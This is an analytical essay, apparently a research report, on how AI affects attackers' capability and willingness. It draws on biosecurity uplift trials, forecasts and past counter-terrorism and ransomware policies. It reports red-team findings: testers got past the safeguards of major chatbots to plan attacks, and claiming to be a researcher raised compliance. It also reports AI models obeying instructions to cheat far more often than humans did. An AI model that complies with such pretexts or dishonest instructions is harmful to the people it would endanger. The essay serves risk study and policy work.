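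Those percentages represent about four people and five, a difference of one person. With groups of that size, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI had more than tripled the share who finished, to about 22%. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold improvement, but not against a doubling.

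*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere, gives the full account of the trial in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions. The trial took place entirely on computers, and some participants spent up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of questions for which the researchers had experts' scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices weren't getting the full benefit of AI.

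| Trial | Participants and task | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups writing a plan | Internet only | Average score of 63% with AI, 25% without |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices in a laboratory | Internet only | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Novices answering questions on computers | Internet only | About four times as accurate with AI |

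The obvious explanation for the different results is that a chatbot can answer questions but can't do the laboratory work. A skilled biologist notices when something looks wrong and knows what to try next, which is hard to learn from text. Models have become good at written questions about this know-how. Zhang reports that on one such test in 2025, the best models, some of them open-weight, scored within five percentage points of human experts' estimated score. The laboratory results suggest that a model's high score on such a test doesn't fully translate into better laboratory work by the people using it.

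Another possibility is that the models were too weak. Active Site used models from mid-2025, and stronger ones were available by the time it published. Long trials will always have this problem, because recruiting people, running the experiment and analysing the results takes months.

Researchers don't yet know whether AI helps novices more than experts. An OpenAI trial published in January 2024 tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Using GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, though neither gain was statistically significant. Novices have more to learn, but experts know what to ask and are better at spotting a wrong answer. If experts gain more, safeguards designed to stop novices focus on the wrong people, as roughly happened with the toxin research that Anthropic found.

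### Volunteers and attackers

None of these volunteers was trying to kill anybody. Random assignment makes the two groups about equally determined, which is necessary for a fair comparison but means a trial can't show how much determination matters.

Attackers differ from volunteers in ways that could make AI either more or less useful to them. A determined attacker can read for a year and start again after each failure, so they might eventually succeed without AI and gain less from it than a volunteer who has only a few weeks. But a year is also long enough to become much better at using AI. Attackers also have to obtain materials without alerting the police, whereas researchers supply the volunteers in a laboratory trial.

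AI might also stop people from giving up, because a chatbot is always available and can keep answering questions. Researchers could check this fairly easily by recording how many people in each group stop trying, and when. But volunteers who quit lose only some interesting work, so when they quit is a poor guide to when an extremist would abandon a cause.

Zhang's scheme for profiling attackers, which covers six attributes but not motive, would fix part of the problem. Researchers would have to state beforehand what kind of attacker their volunteers represent, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial. The attribute closest to persistence is the attacker's time horizon. By that standard, a two-day trial represents attackers willing to spend only two days on mass murder, who are probably not the main danger.

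Even modest uplift could increase the number of attempts. In the earlier invented example, an attacker preferred a mass-casualty attack to a conventional one if its chance of success was above 1.8%. Suppose the chance is 1.5%, so the attacker chooses the conventional attack. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, the chance rises to 2.1% and the attacker switches to the mass-casualty attack. But they would switch only if they noticed the improvement, and an uplift trial doesn't measure what attackers believe.

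### Tests with mock terrorists

Other researchers have tested whether chatbots will help someone who seems to be planning an attack. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, did so covertly. According to its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, GAO's testers used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, write that the testers got past the safeguards on four platforms and produced plans for attacking an electrical grid and for building an explosive. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) identifies the four as Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini.

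The test is good evidence that the safeguards on leading products can fail. It is much weaker evidence that AI adds to what people can already do, because professional investigators could probably have written a decent plan with a search engine. A plan can also look viable on paper and fail in practice, as Aum Shinrikyo found many times.

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works against terrorists' use of the internet, has tested far more models. *Guardrails Under Test* describes its 2026 pilot, which graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. About a third of the responses gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. The testers asked each question once, did not follow up and did not try to get round refusals, so a persistent user would probably have got more help.

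The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about staying hidden, planning and running autonomous operations. Developers seem to have prepared for the most obvious questions, but the former Boko Haram members whom Juelich interviewed had used AI for ordinary planning of the kind the models usually helped with.

The testers also varied the reason they gave. The models complied 17% of the time when the testers stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when they claimed to be researchers. Many safeguards therefore depend partly on the user's stated motive, which is easy to fake. They will stop people who admit they want to hurt someone, and those tend to be the less capable attackers. But a model that ignored the stated purpose would have to refuse many real researchers or help many more attackers.

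Unlike GAO, Tech Against Terrorism also compared the chatbots with the web. It ran equivalent searches, collected what a competent person would find in a similar time, and graded the difference. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information. This method comes closer to measuring uplift, though it compares texts and not what people do with them.

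Fichten (2026), in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, reports that three in five of more than 130 models failed a larger round of tests in October. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, so it could refuse hundreds of requests and still fail. That is a reasonable standard for a safety test, since one answer may be enough, but the result doesn't mean that a terrorist has a 60% chance of getting useful help.

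The share of models that fail hardly matters to someone determined to find help, who can try another model after each refusal. The tests show that help is available, but they don't measure how many people want it. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) notes that the researchers found no evidence of extremists using the tested models, apart from one extremist chatbot. This is only mildly reassuring, because it took interviews with former fighters to discover how much Boko Haram was using AI.

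### Delegation and dishonesty

Experiments on willingness are much rarer. The best known are the 13 studies in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, which Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. The studies had more than 8,000 participants and tested whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them.

In the basic task, participants saw a die roll and reported the result. They earned more for higher numbers, so someone who saw a two could gain by reporting a six. When people reported the result themselves, about 95% were honest.

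Other participants had a machine report for them. Some gave it explicit rules, some chose the examples it would learn from, and some set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Only 12% to 16% of those who set a goal stayed honest. They could profit from false reports without ever telling the machine to lie. Explicit rules made the cheating harder to ignore and led to much less of it.

In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or an AI model. They did not always ask the AI to cheat more often than they asked the human. The main difference was that the AI models were more likely to comply. When told to cheat fully in the die-roll task, human agents complied 42% of the time and the AI models 93%. Adding warnings to the models' instructions reduced compliance, and the most effective warnings explicitly prohibited cheating in that particular task.

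Cheating for small sums is very weak evidence of how many people would commit mass murder. Misreporting a die roll harms no identifiable person, and nobody goes to prison for it. Most participants were willing to cheat once they could do it indirectly, whereas Bostrom's residual of people who can't be deterred might be one person in a million. We can't extrapolate from the first group to the second by assuming that delegation multiplies every kind of wrongdoing by the same amount.

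The effect should also depend on motive. Terrorists who regard killing as a duty have no guilt for AI to relieve. People who want money and would rather not think about the victims are much more like the participants. For example, a fraudster could tell an AI agent to maximise income and never ask how it does so. The experiment is therefore more relevant to reckless harm for profit than to terrorism.

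The result about compliance may matter more for large attacks because it concerns accomplices, and a plot that needs several people can collapse when one refuses or goes to the police. Suppose a plan needs five helpers to agree, and each decides independently. At the human rate in the die-roll task, all five would agree about 1% of the time, and at the machine rate about 70%. These figures are only illustrative, since terrorists recruit people who share their beliefs and models refuse murder more often than petty cheating. But by replacing human accomplices, AI could remove a check on violence that doesn't depend on how much the attacker knows.

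### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have to estimate how many people will try to cause a catastrophe as well as how many could succeed. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of predicting events. In the survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute asked them for the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, whether deliberately or by accident.

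The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical problems. Over ten years, those figures amount to about 3% and 14%. Most of the forecasters did not expect models to become that capable until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that a model released in April 2025 already was. By the experts' own reasoning, the higher risk therefore already applied.

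The experts thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. Their median estimate fell to 0.4% if companies kept such models closed and well protected, and governments required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. Both measures are deterrence by denial, so the experts apparently thought the risk could fall nearly to its old level even if people's motives stayed the same. But the estimate applies only if both measures are in place and work, and one capable open-weight model would defeat the first.

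A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers AI risks more generally. Between May and June 2026, the median expert on its panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%.

The panel's forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They ranked people turning AI into a weapon lower, alongside transport accidents. The 62% is therefore not an estimate of the risk from terrorists, and much of it would remain even if everybody had good intentions.

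The institute also asked how much depended on the speed of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. A global catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years.

| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
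| AI-related global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related global catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Reported cybercrime losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The forecast of $70 billion by 2031 would mean growth of about 22% a year, and the forecast of $46 billion only about 14%. Even with rapid progress, the median expert expects losses to grow more slowly than they have been growing. The experts don't seem to be extrapolating wildly, and they may be right to expect a slowdown, since fast growth seldom lasts.

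The catastrophe figures are harder to assess because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to use the result, and the experts have no similar events to learn from. I give some weight to the experts' agreement that faster progress means more risk, but very little to the difference between 1% and 2%.

### More attackers or more attempts

The cyber risk model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* is more explicit about how many people try. Murray, Quarks and colleagues, who built it, divide the volume of attacks in two:

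**Expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × success rate × damage per success**

The division is useful because the same volume of attacks can have different causes. If AI doubles the number of attacks, there could be twice as many attackers, or the existing ones could each attack twice as often. Arresting a few prolific gangs would help a lot if existing attackers had become more active, but there might be no such gangs to arrest if the increase came from new attackers.

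Murray and colleagues applied the model to nine scenarios and estimated the harm in each without AI, using case histories and reports on real attackers. They then asked how each factor would change if AI could solve problems of a given difficulty on two tests of hacking skill. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, discussed their disagreements and gave a second set. AI models made the estimates for the other eight. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of possible harm.

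The model's estimate of harm is higher with the AI of 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor accounts for most of the increase, but a 20% rise in each of the four factors would slightly more than double the harm. AI doesn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or strong attackers more than weak ones.

In one espionage scenario, however, the model predicts fewer attacks with AI. This makes sense if spies want particular secrets and stop when they have them. Suppose an agency wants files from ten organisations and keeps trying each one until it succeeds. With a 20% chance per attempt, it needs 50 attempts on average. If AI raises the chance to 50%, it needs only 20, and it still gets all ten sets of files.

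Unlike a spy with a set list of targets, an extortionist makes money from every new victim, so a higher success rate is a reason to attack more often. How better tools affect the number of attacks therefore depends on the attacker's motive. An analyst who had only the total number of attacks would miss that a fall in recorded attempts could mean spies are doing better.

The estimates of volume are the weakest part of the model. The experts disagreed far more about the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage than about the chances of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed one, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But a test of hacking skill also doesn't measure how many people want to commit crimes. The AI models that stood in for experts tended to give lower estimates of these quantities and were more confident in them, but that confidence isn't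 very reassuring given how widely the human experts disagreed. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

### Forecasting attempts at terrorism

There is even less evidence on terrorism, so Kempkey and colleagues give only verbal ratings. They use the British intelligence services' scale, on which "likely" means a probability of roughly 55% to 75%. They consider three ways in which smaller wars and AI might add to catastrophic terrorism, and their ratings for attempts differ across the three.

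Kempkey and colleagues think fighters who bring skills home from a war are unlikely to increase the number of attempts but likely to make attempts more successful. This seems right for people who were already willing to attack. AI help with planning is likely to increase both the number of attempts and their success once AI agents are capable enough. AI might also let scattered groups cooperate without years of building trust. Kempkey and colleagues say it is a realistic possibility that this would lead to more attempts, but they are least confident in this forecast because it would be unprecedented.

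Their example of spreading skills is drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn about drones, but most of the growth came before those reports. The figures show how quickly people who are already violent can adopt a new method, but not that the method made anyone violent. Some drone attacks may have replaced shootings.

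Written scenarios can simply assume that someone attempts an attack. *Dark Speculation* (2025) suggests describing a possible catastrophe step by step, as the US government does when it asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined terrorist attack. Its biological scenario draws on the writer Holden Karnofsky's version of the argument that AI could give skill to people who already want to kill. The scenario begins when a person with terrorist intentions gets access to a powerful AI system, so experts can estimate the later steps carefully without asking how many such people there are.

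*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, also takes an attack as given, but deliberately, because a pre-mortem means assuming that something has gone wrong and working out how it might have happened. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may occur.

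According to Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the paper defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Casper chose these thresholds because they resemble those in some AI laws, but they are far below a catastrophe. NotPetya did ten times the threshold amount of damage. The Orlando nightclub shooter, using only guns, killed 49 people and wounded dozens, which is on the same scale as the casualty threshold.

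Casper told Pazzanese that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. This rules out only closed models with good safeguards, and after an attack people will be tempted to describe whatever safeguards failed as poor. The prediction would be easier to test if somebody rated the main models' safeguards now. It also applies only if an attack happens, so we could not work out how likely an attack was even from nine correct predictions.

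### Combining trials with forecasts

The biological trials and the epidemic survey seem to conflict. Active Site's best estimate was that AI made success on a typical laboratory task 1.4 times as likely, while the experts surveyed thought AI could make a human-caused epidemic five times as likely.

Both could be right. If an attack took five separate steps and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be about 5.4 times as likely to succeed. Or attacks could be only 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but with about 3.6 times as many attempts. The experts were also imagining more capable models than the novices had used. A single yearly percentage doesn't show which of these the experts had in mind, and the right response depends on it. Better control of materials could offset a higher success rate, but a surge in attempts would call for police and perhaps for attention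 to why people wanted to attack.

Forecasting surveys would be more useful if they had separate questions about attempts and successes. Attempts are more common than catastrophes, so researchers could check those forecasts sooner, at least where police or companies detect the attempts. Researchers could also ask forecasters to predict the result of a laboratory trial before it ends, and give more weight to those who do well. That would improve estimates of capability, but not of how many people want to use it. To estimate that number, researchers need to observe people who are already breaking the law, as in the field experiments on deterring hackers.

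## What happened when policy changed attackers' incentives

Counting attacks before and after a government changes incentives on a known date can show how much those incentives matter to people who are already breaking the law. The best-studied case began on 5 January 1973, when American airports started screening passengers with metal detectors after years of frequent hijackings. Airports in other countries did the same around then.

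### Metal detectors and hijackers

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Counting only hijackings would miss any hijackers who turned to something else, so they modelled several kinds of attack together. In a simplified version with just hijackings (H) and kidnappings (K), the equation for hijackings in quarter t is

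**H(t) = a + b × H(t − 1) + c × K(t − 1) + d × P(t) + e(t)**

P is 0 before 1973 and 1 afterwards, and e is chance variation. The coefficient c shows whether more kidnappings in one quarter are associated with more or fewer hijackings in the next, and d is the immediate effect of the metal detectors. A second equation of the same form models kidnappings.

The long-run effect can differ from the immediate one because the number of attacks in one quarter affects the number in the next. Suppose the detectors immediately add four kidnappings a quarter, and each extra kidnapping leads to 0.2 more in the following quarter. The increase then settles at 4 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 5 a quarter.

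Gaibulloev and Sandler, in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, give the results, including those of a later update.

| Change in attacks per quarter | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | Down by just over 12 | Not given |
| Other hostage-taking | Up by about 4 | Up by just over 5 |
| Attacks with casualties | Up by 8.83 | Up by 12.38 |

Hijackings of that period usually killed few people, so terrorists who switched to kidnapping and assassination could do more harm with fewer attacks. Enders and Sandler found the same pattern when the American government fortified its embassies. Attackers then seized fewer buildings but assassinated more people.

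The last row of the table is hard to believe in full, because it implies that almost every hijacking the detectors prevented led to an attack that killed or injured somebody. Terrorism may have been getting bloodier in the 1970s for other reasons, and a variable that switches from 0 to 1 in 1973 also captures any other lasting change from that year.

The people who stopped hijacking may not have been the ones who took up kidnapping. Many hijackers only wanted to get to Cuba. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) counts forcing an American plane to Cuba as international terrorism if the purpose was political, such as seeking asylum. Someone who gave up on reaching Cuba would have no reason to kidnap a diplomat instead. Meanwhile, left-wing groups in Argentina were kidnapping foreign executives for ransom, which had little to do with airport security.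 Some of the apparent shift from hijacking to kidnapping could therefore be a coincidence.

In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) separated hijackers by motive. They studied how the time between attempts changed after each new policy, mainly using 828 hijackings from before 1986. The measures of early 1973 made non-terrorist hijackings less frequent but had no significant effect on terrorist ones. This could mean that terrorists cared less about being stopped or caught. But the data included few terrorist cases, and only five of them began in the United States.

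Would-be hijackers also seem to have responded only to measures they noticed. Tighter screening of passengers and bags, introduced about 18 months before the detectors, had no significant overall effect on attempts. Dugan and colleagues suggest this was because the screening was less visible.

Their results can't separate the effect of denial from that of punishment, because the detectors arrived within weeks of police at the checkpoints and an agreement between the United States and Cuba to punish or return hijackers. Punishment was also becoming more certain and severe. Landes, in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, reports that the authorities caught every offender from 1973 to 1976, and that sentences in 1972–1974 averaged almost 30 years. He estimates that without the screening and the higher chance of arrest, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976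 than the 11 that took place.

Making hijackings fail also helped prevent later attempts, because successful hijackings inspired imitators. Dugan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which each successful American hijacking for extortion led to about two more attempts. They estimate that the success rate for hijackings from American airports fell from 30% to 5% after the 1973 measures. Together, these figures give a rough estimate of the effect. At a 30% success rate, one attempt leads to 0.6 more on average, and those lead to others, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 attempts. At 5%, the total is about 1.1.

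The net effect of airport security on terrorism is unclear. A 2006 review of five studies, summarised by CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme evaluations, found that airport security reduced hijackings by about 6 per period and increased other attacks by about 6.8, with no significant change in the total. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) looked only at groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors were introduced, which is a better test of whether the same people changed methods. It found a mixture of displacement to other attacks and the opposite effect, in which protecting one target also reduces attacks on others.

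Displacement occurs but is seldom complete, and its size depends on what the attacker wanted. Barriers also have to keep up with attackers' methods. By around 1980, hijackers were threatening crews with bottles of supposedly flammable liquid, which metal detectors can't find.

### Bans on paying ransoms

A ban on ransom payments is meant to make attacks unprofitable by penalizing victims who pay. In 2021, North Carolina banned state agencies and local governments from paying ransoms or communicating with the attackers, under North Carolina Statutes' *State entities and ransomware payments*. Florida's ban took effect on 1 July 2022. It came with a requirement to report ransomware attacks within 12 hours, according to Hunton's *Florida Enacts Law Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Cyber Ransoms*.

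The Ransomware Task Force, a group of experts from companies, governments and non-profits, says attacks in the two states have not decreased. Brett Callow, an analyst at the security company Emsisoft who wants a complete ban on payments, considers this evidence too limited in scope, according to K-12 Dive, which covers American schools. His objection is reasonable because Florida began requiring reports the same day it banned payments, so recorded attacks could have risen even if real ones had fallen.

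A state ban also barely affects a gang's income. If the ban stops one victim in twenty from paying, the gang loses at most about 5% of its revenue. It could save some effort by avoiding these victims, but only if it can identify them before attacking. Jen Ellis, a co-chair of the task force, expects little from bans in single states and thinks a national ban covering companies would reach further, according to Government Technology's *Banning Ransomware Payments Brings New Challenges*.

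Britain plans a partial ban on ransom payments. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), published on 3 December, announces that the ban will cover the whole public sector and operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. It is not yet law, and the government intends to include it in a National Security Bill. Medium and large organisations will have to report attacks within 72 hours.

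The UK's planned ban on ransom payments is weaker than earlier versions. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that the government has said nothing more about a proposal to make victims outside the ban notify officials before paying, which would have let officials block some payments. The government will tell infrastructure operators that the ban covers them but won't publish a list of them. Keeping the list secret makes sense for security, but an attacker who doesn't know that a company can't pay has no reason to avoid it. A government spokesperson did not respond when asked about this.

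To be deterred, attackers also have to believe that a ban on ransom payments will hold when lives are at risk. A Pennsylvania bill would have allowed payment after the governor declared a disaster (StateScoop, 2022). Such an exception gives gangs a reason to cause a disaster, but without the exception, a hospital that can't restore its own systems may be out of action for weeks. In *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments*, Daniel, Davis and colleagues (2024) therefore want governments to help organisations prepare before a ban, especially in health care and education, where money is short. I think this order is sensible because a victim with working backups may not need to pay, with or without a ban.

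### Takedowns, sanctions and safe havens

Police can attack a gang's business directly. In 2022 the FBI got inside the ransomware gang Hive's systems and spent about seven months secretly giving victims the keys to unlock their files. The FBI estimated that this saved victims $130 million in ransoms. The operation denied Hive income, but it could not deter the gang's members until the FBI revealed it in January 2023, because they didn't know why they were losing money.

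In February 2024, police led by Britain's National Crime Agency took over the website of LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang. They displayed messages to affiliates who logged in, to make them wonder what the police knew about them, and in May they named the man they believed ran the gang. LockBit had a new site running within a week of the takeover, but the agency said the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain were down 73%.

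Those figures cover only one gang, and affiliates can work for another. RansomHub, which appeared in the same month, became one of the most active gangs of the year. Total ransom payments did fall in 2024. Distrust among criminals and victims' growing reluctance to pay may both have contributed, but it's impossible to tell from the totals how much each mattered.

A takedown can also make a gang more dangerous. After the FBI seized ALPHV's websites in December 2023, the gang's administrator lifted its rules against attacking hospitals. American agencies later reported that health care had become the most common sector among the gang's listed victims. The attack on Change Healthcare came two months after the seizure. Terrorists reacted similarly after the United States bombed Libya in 1986. Attacks on American and British targets rose sharply, then fell, and Gaibulloev and Sandler report that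 the average number did not change in the end.

Sanctions are useful when police can't reach the attackers. They freeze any assets the attackers hold in the country and make it illegal to pay them, so they too work largely by deterring victims from paying. The US Treasury sanctioned the Russian gang Evil Corp in December 2019. Security researchers then saw the gang repeatedly rename its ransomware and later use LockBit's, apparently so that victims would not realise whom they were paying. The gang carried on under other names, though it probably lost some time and had to pay LockBit a commission.

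Enforcement has been light. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, according to the Cabinet Office, but Martin reports that the authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only this year. Victims who don't expect to be investigated have little reason to find out who is demanding the ransom.

Most of the gangs that attack Britain operate from Russia, which does not extradite its citizens and informally tolerates the gangs as long as they leave Russian targets alone. DarkSide's software checked a computer's language settings to avoid Russian victims. In Becker's terms, the chance of punishment is close to zero for attacks abroad and much higher for attacks at home. The gangs' choice of victims is good evidence that they respond to punishment when they expect it.

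A government that shelters criminals can also start arresting them. In January 2022, Russia's security service arrested members of the gang REvil and said it had acted at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the cooperation soon ended. The arrests suggest that Russia could do much more against such gangs if it wanted to. A foreign government that wants more arrests therefore has to change Russian officials' incentives as well as the criminals'.

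### Warning young hackers

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services known as booters sell these attacks for a few pounds, often to young people who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. Many customers may not realise that buying an attack is a crime, so a warning could change how risky they think it is.

In December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency began buying search advertisements aimed at people in the UK who searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The advertisements said that such attacks are illegal. Researchers at Cambridge compared recorded attacks on British victims with attacks on victims elsewhere. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reports that a few thousand pounds of advertising stopped the growth of attacks on the UK for six months, while attacks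 on other countries continued to rise.

The comparison is fairly convincing, although it assumes that British customers mostly attack people in Britain. If they had switched to victims abroad, attacks there would also have risen. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. Warnings seem to deter people who are about to buy, but not to change what the next group of teenagers thinks.

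Seizing the booters' websites had a shorter effect. In December 2018, police seized 15 web addresses and shut down eight services, and attacks fell for a few weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one service was back within three days, at an address its owner had registered six months earlier and kept in reserve.

Randomized experiments are rare, but David Maimon and colleagues reported two in 2014. They set up hundreds of computers for hackers to break into, and some of the computers displayed a legal warning once an intruder was inside. The warning shortened intruders' visits, but it did not make them leave at once or come back less often. Many break-ins are automated, so the warning may have had no effect on some intruders because nobody was there to read it.

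These studies suggest that mild deterrence can work on people who are curious, inexperienced and not strongly committed. They are poor evidence about ransomware affiliates, who know they are breaking the law, and worse evidence about terrorists.

### Explosives and synthetic DNA

Controls on materials affect everyone who needs those materials, whatever their motive. The European Union has restricted explosive precursors, ordinary chemicals that people can turn into bombs, since 2014. The original rules let governments choose between banning public sales, issuing licences and, for some chemicals, keeping a register of buyers. Practice varied so much between countries that a buyer could look for a more lenient one. Under stricter rules that have applied since February 2021, members of the public can't buy the restricted chemicals above set strengths unless their country issues licences, and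 sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

Farmers and other professionals can still buy restricted bomb ingredients, which leaves a gap. The man who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 had set up a farming business to buy fertiliser for his bomb. A seller might find such a customer suspicious, but only after checking more than the paperwork.

Nobody has shown how many attacks the rules prevented. Terrorists used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017, all after the original rules took effect. Others used trucks and knives. The shift to vehicles is consistent with the rules pushing attackers towards other weapons, but Islamic State was also urging its supporters to use vehicles because they needed no preparation. Public Safety Canada, summarising the 2006 review, says there is almost no high-quality evaluation of counter-terrorism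 measures in general.

Screening DNA orders is a similar control for biology. Some companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Companies then began to take precautions themselves, and policy developed in reaction to a series of events.

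Screening is still mostly voluntary. The companies in the main industry consortium have claimed to hold about 80% of the market. An attacker who can find out which suppliers don't screen will go to one of them, so the remaining 20% is a much greater risk than it would be if attackers chose suppliers at random.

Screening rules cover more suppliers than comply with them. In 2023, researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The test shows that screening could fail against people who understood it. Less expert buyers might do worse, and might not know that they would probably succeed.

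In 2024 the United States required anyone buying synthetic nucleic acids with federal research money to use suppliers that screen orders. An executive order in May 2025 called for the rule to be replaced within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. The blog The Counterfactual says no country has yet passed a law requiring suppliers to screen orders.

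Proposed laws in the US and EU would require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill by US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would cover every company selling to American customers and test whether its screening works. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would require screening for certain high-risk products, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. It would also cover benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*.

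There is no direct evidence that screening orders deters anyone. Companies seldom publish what they refuse, and a refused order usually turns out to have a harmless explanation. The best indirect evidence is that Aum Shinrikyo avoided legitimate collections of microbes, apparently for fear of being traced. A supplier's records may therefore deter a group that fears a police raid, even if the supplier would have filled the order. I would still require screening because it costs little compared with the harm it might prevent, but the case for it rests on denying attackers what they try to order and on indirect evidence of deterrence, without a measured effect.

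### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

While working in the Netherlands in the 1970s, the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied designs for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or weapons. He took the designs to Pakistan, where he led the uranium programme for its nuclear bomb. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya alone paid it an estimated $100 million. Khan seems to have wanted money and fame, and to have resented the Western monopoly on nuclear technology. The businesspeople who worked with him mostly wanted money.

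The network spread its work across countries where controls were weak or officials did not ask questions. Officials in each country saw only part of the work, so no single exporter had to look like a weapons dealer. A company in Malaysia made thousands of centrifuge parts. The company said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police found that it had broken no law. Dubai had large free-trade zones and few export controls, and the network used it as a hub to repack goods and hide their destination. Suppliers and engineers in Europe, Turkey and South Africa did other parts of the work.

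In October 2003 American and allied authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Khan spent about five years under house arrest. Several of his partners received short sentences or none, so anyone considering the same business could conclude that it brought large profits and only modest penalties.

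The United Nations Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540. It requires every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the export and transit of related materials. Unlike a treaty, it binds countries that never agreed to it. It was meant to leave traffickers no lenient country to move to.

Governments have complied slowly. The resolution sets no penalty for failing to comply, and poorer states often lack the customs officers and specialists to enforce complicated export laws. The United Arab Emirates passed a general export control law in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. A committee tracks which laws each state has adopted, but not what traffickers do. Iran and North Korea kept buying parts through front companies. They may have paid more and waited longer for them, but there is no count of attempted purchases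 before and after 2004 that would show this.

### What carries over to AI

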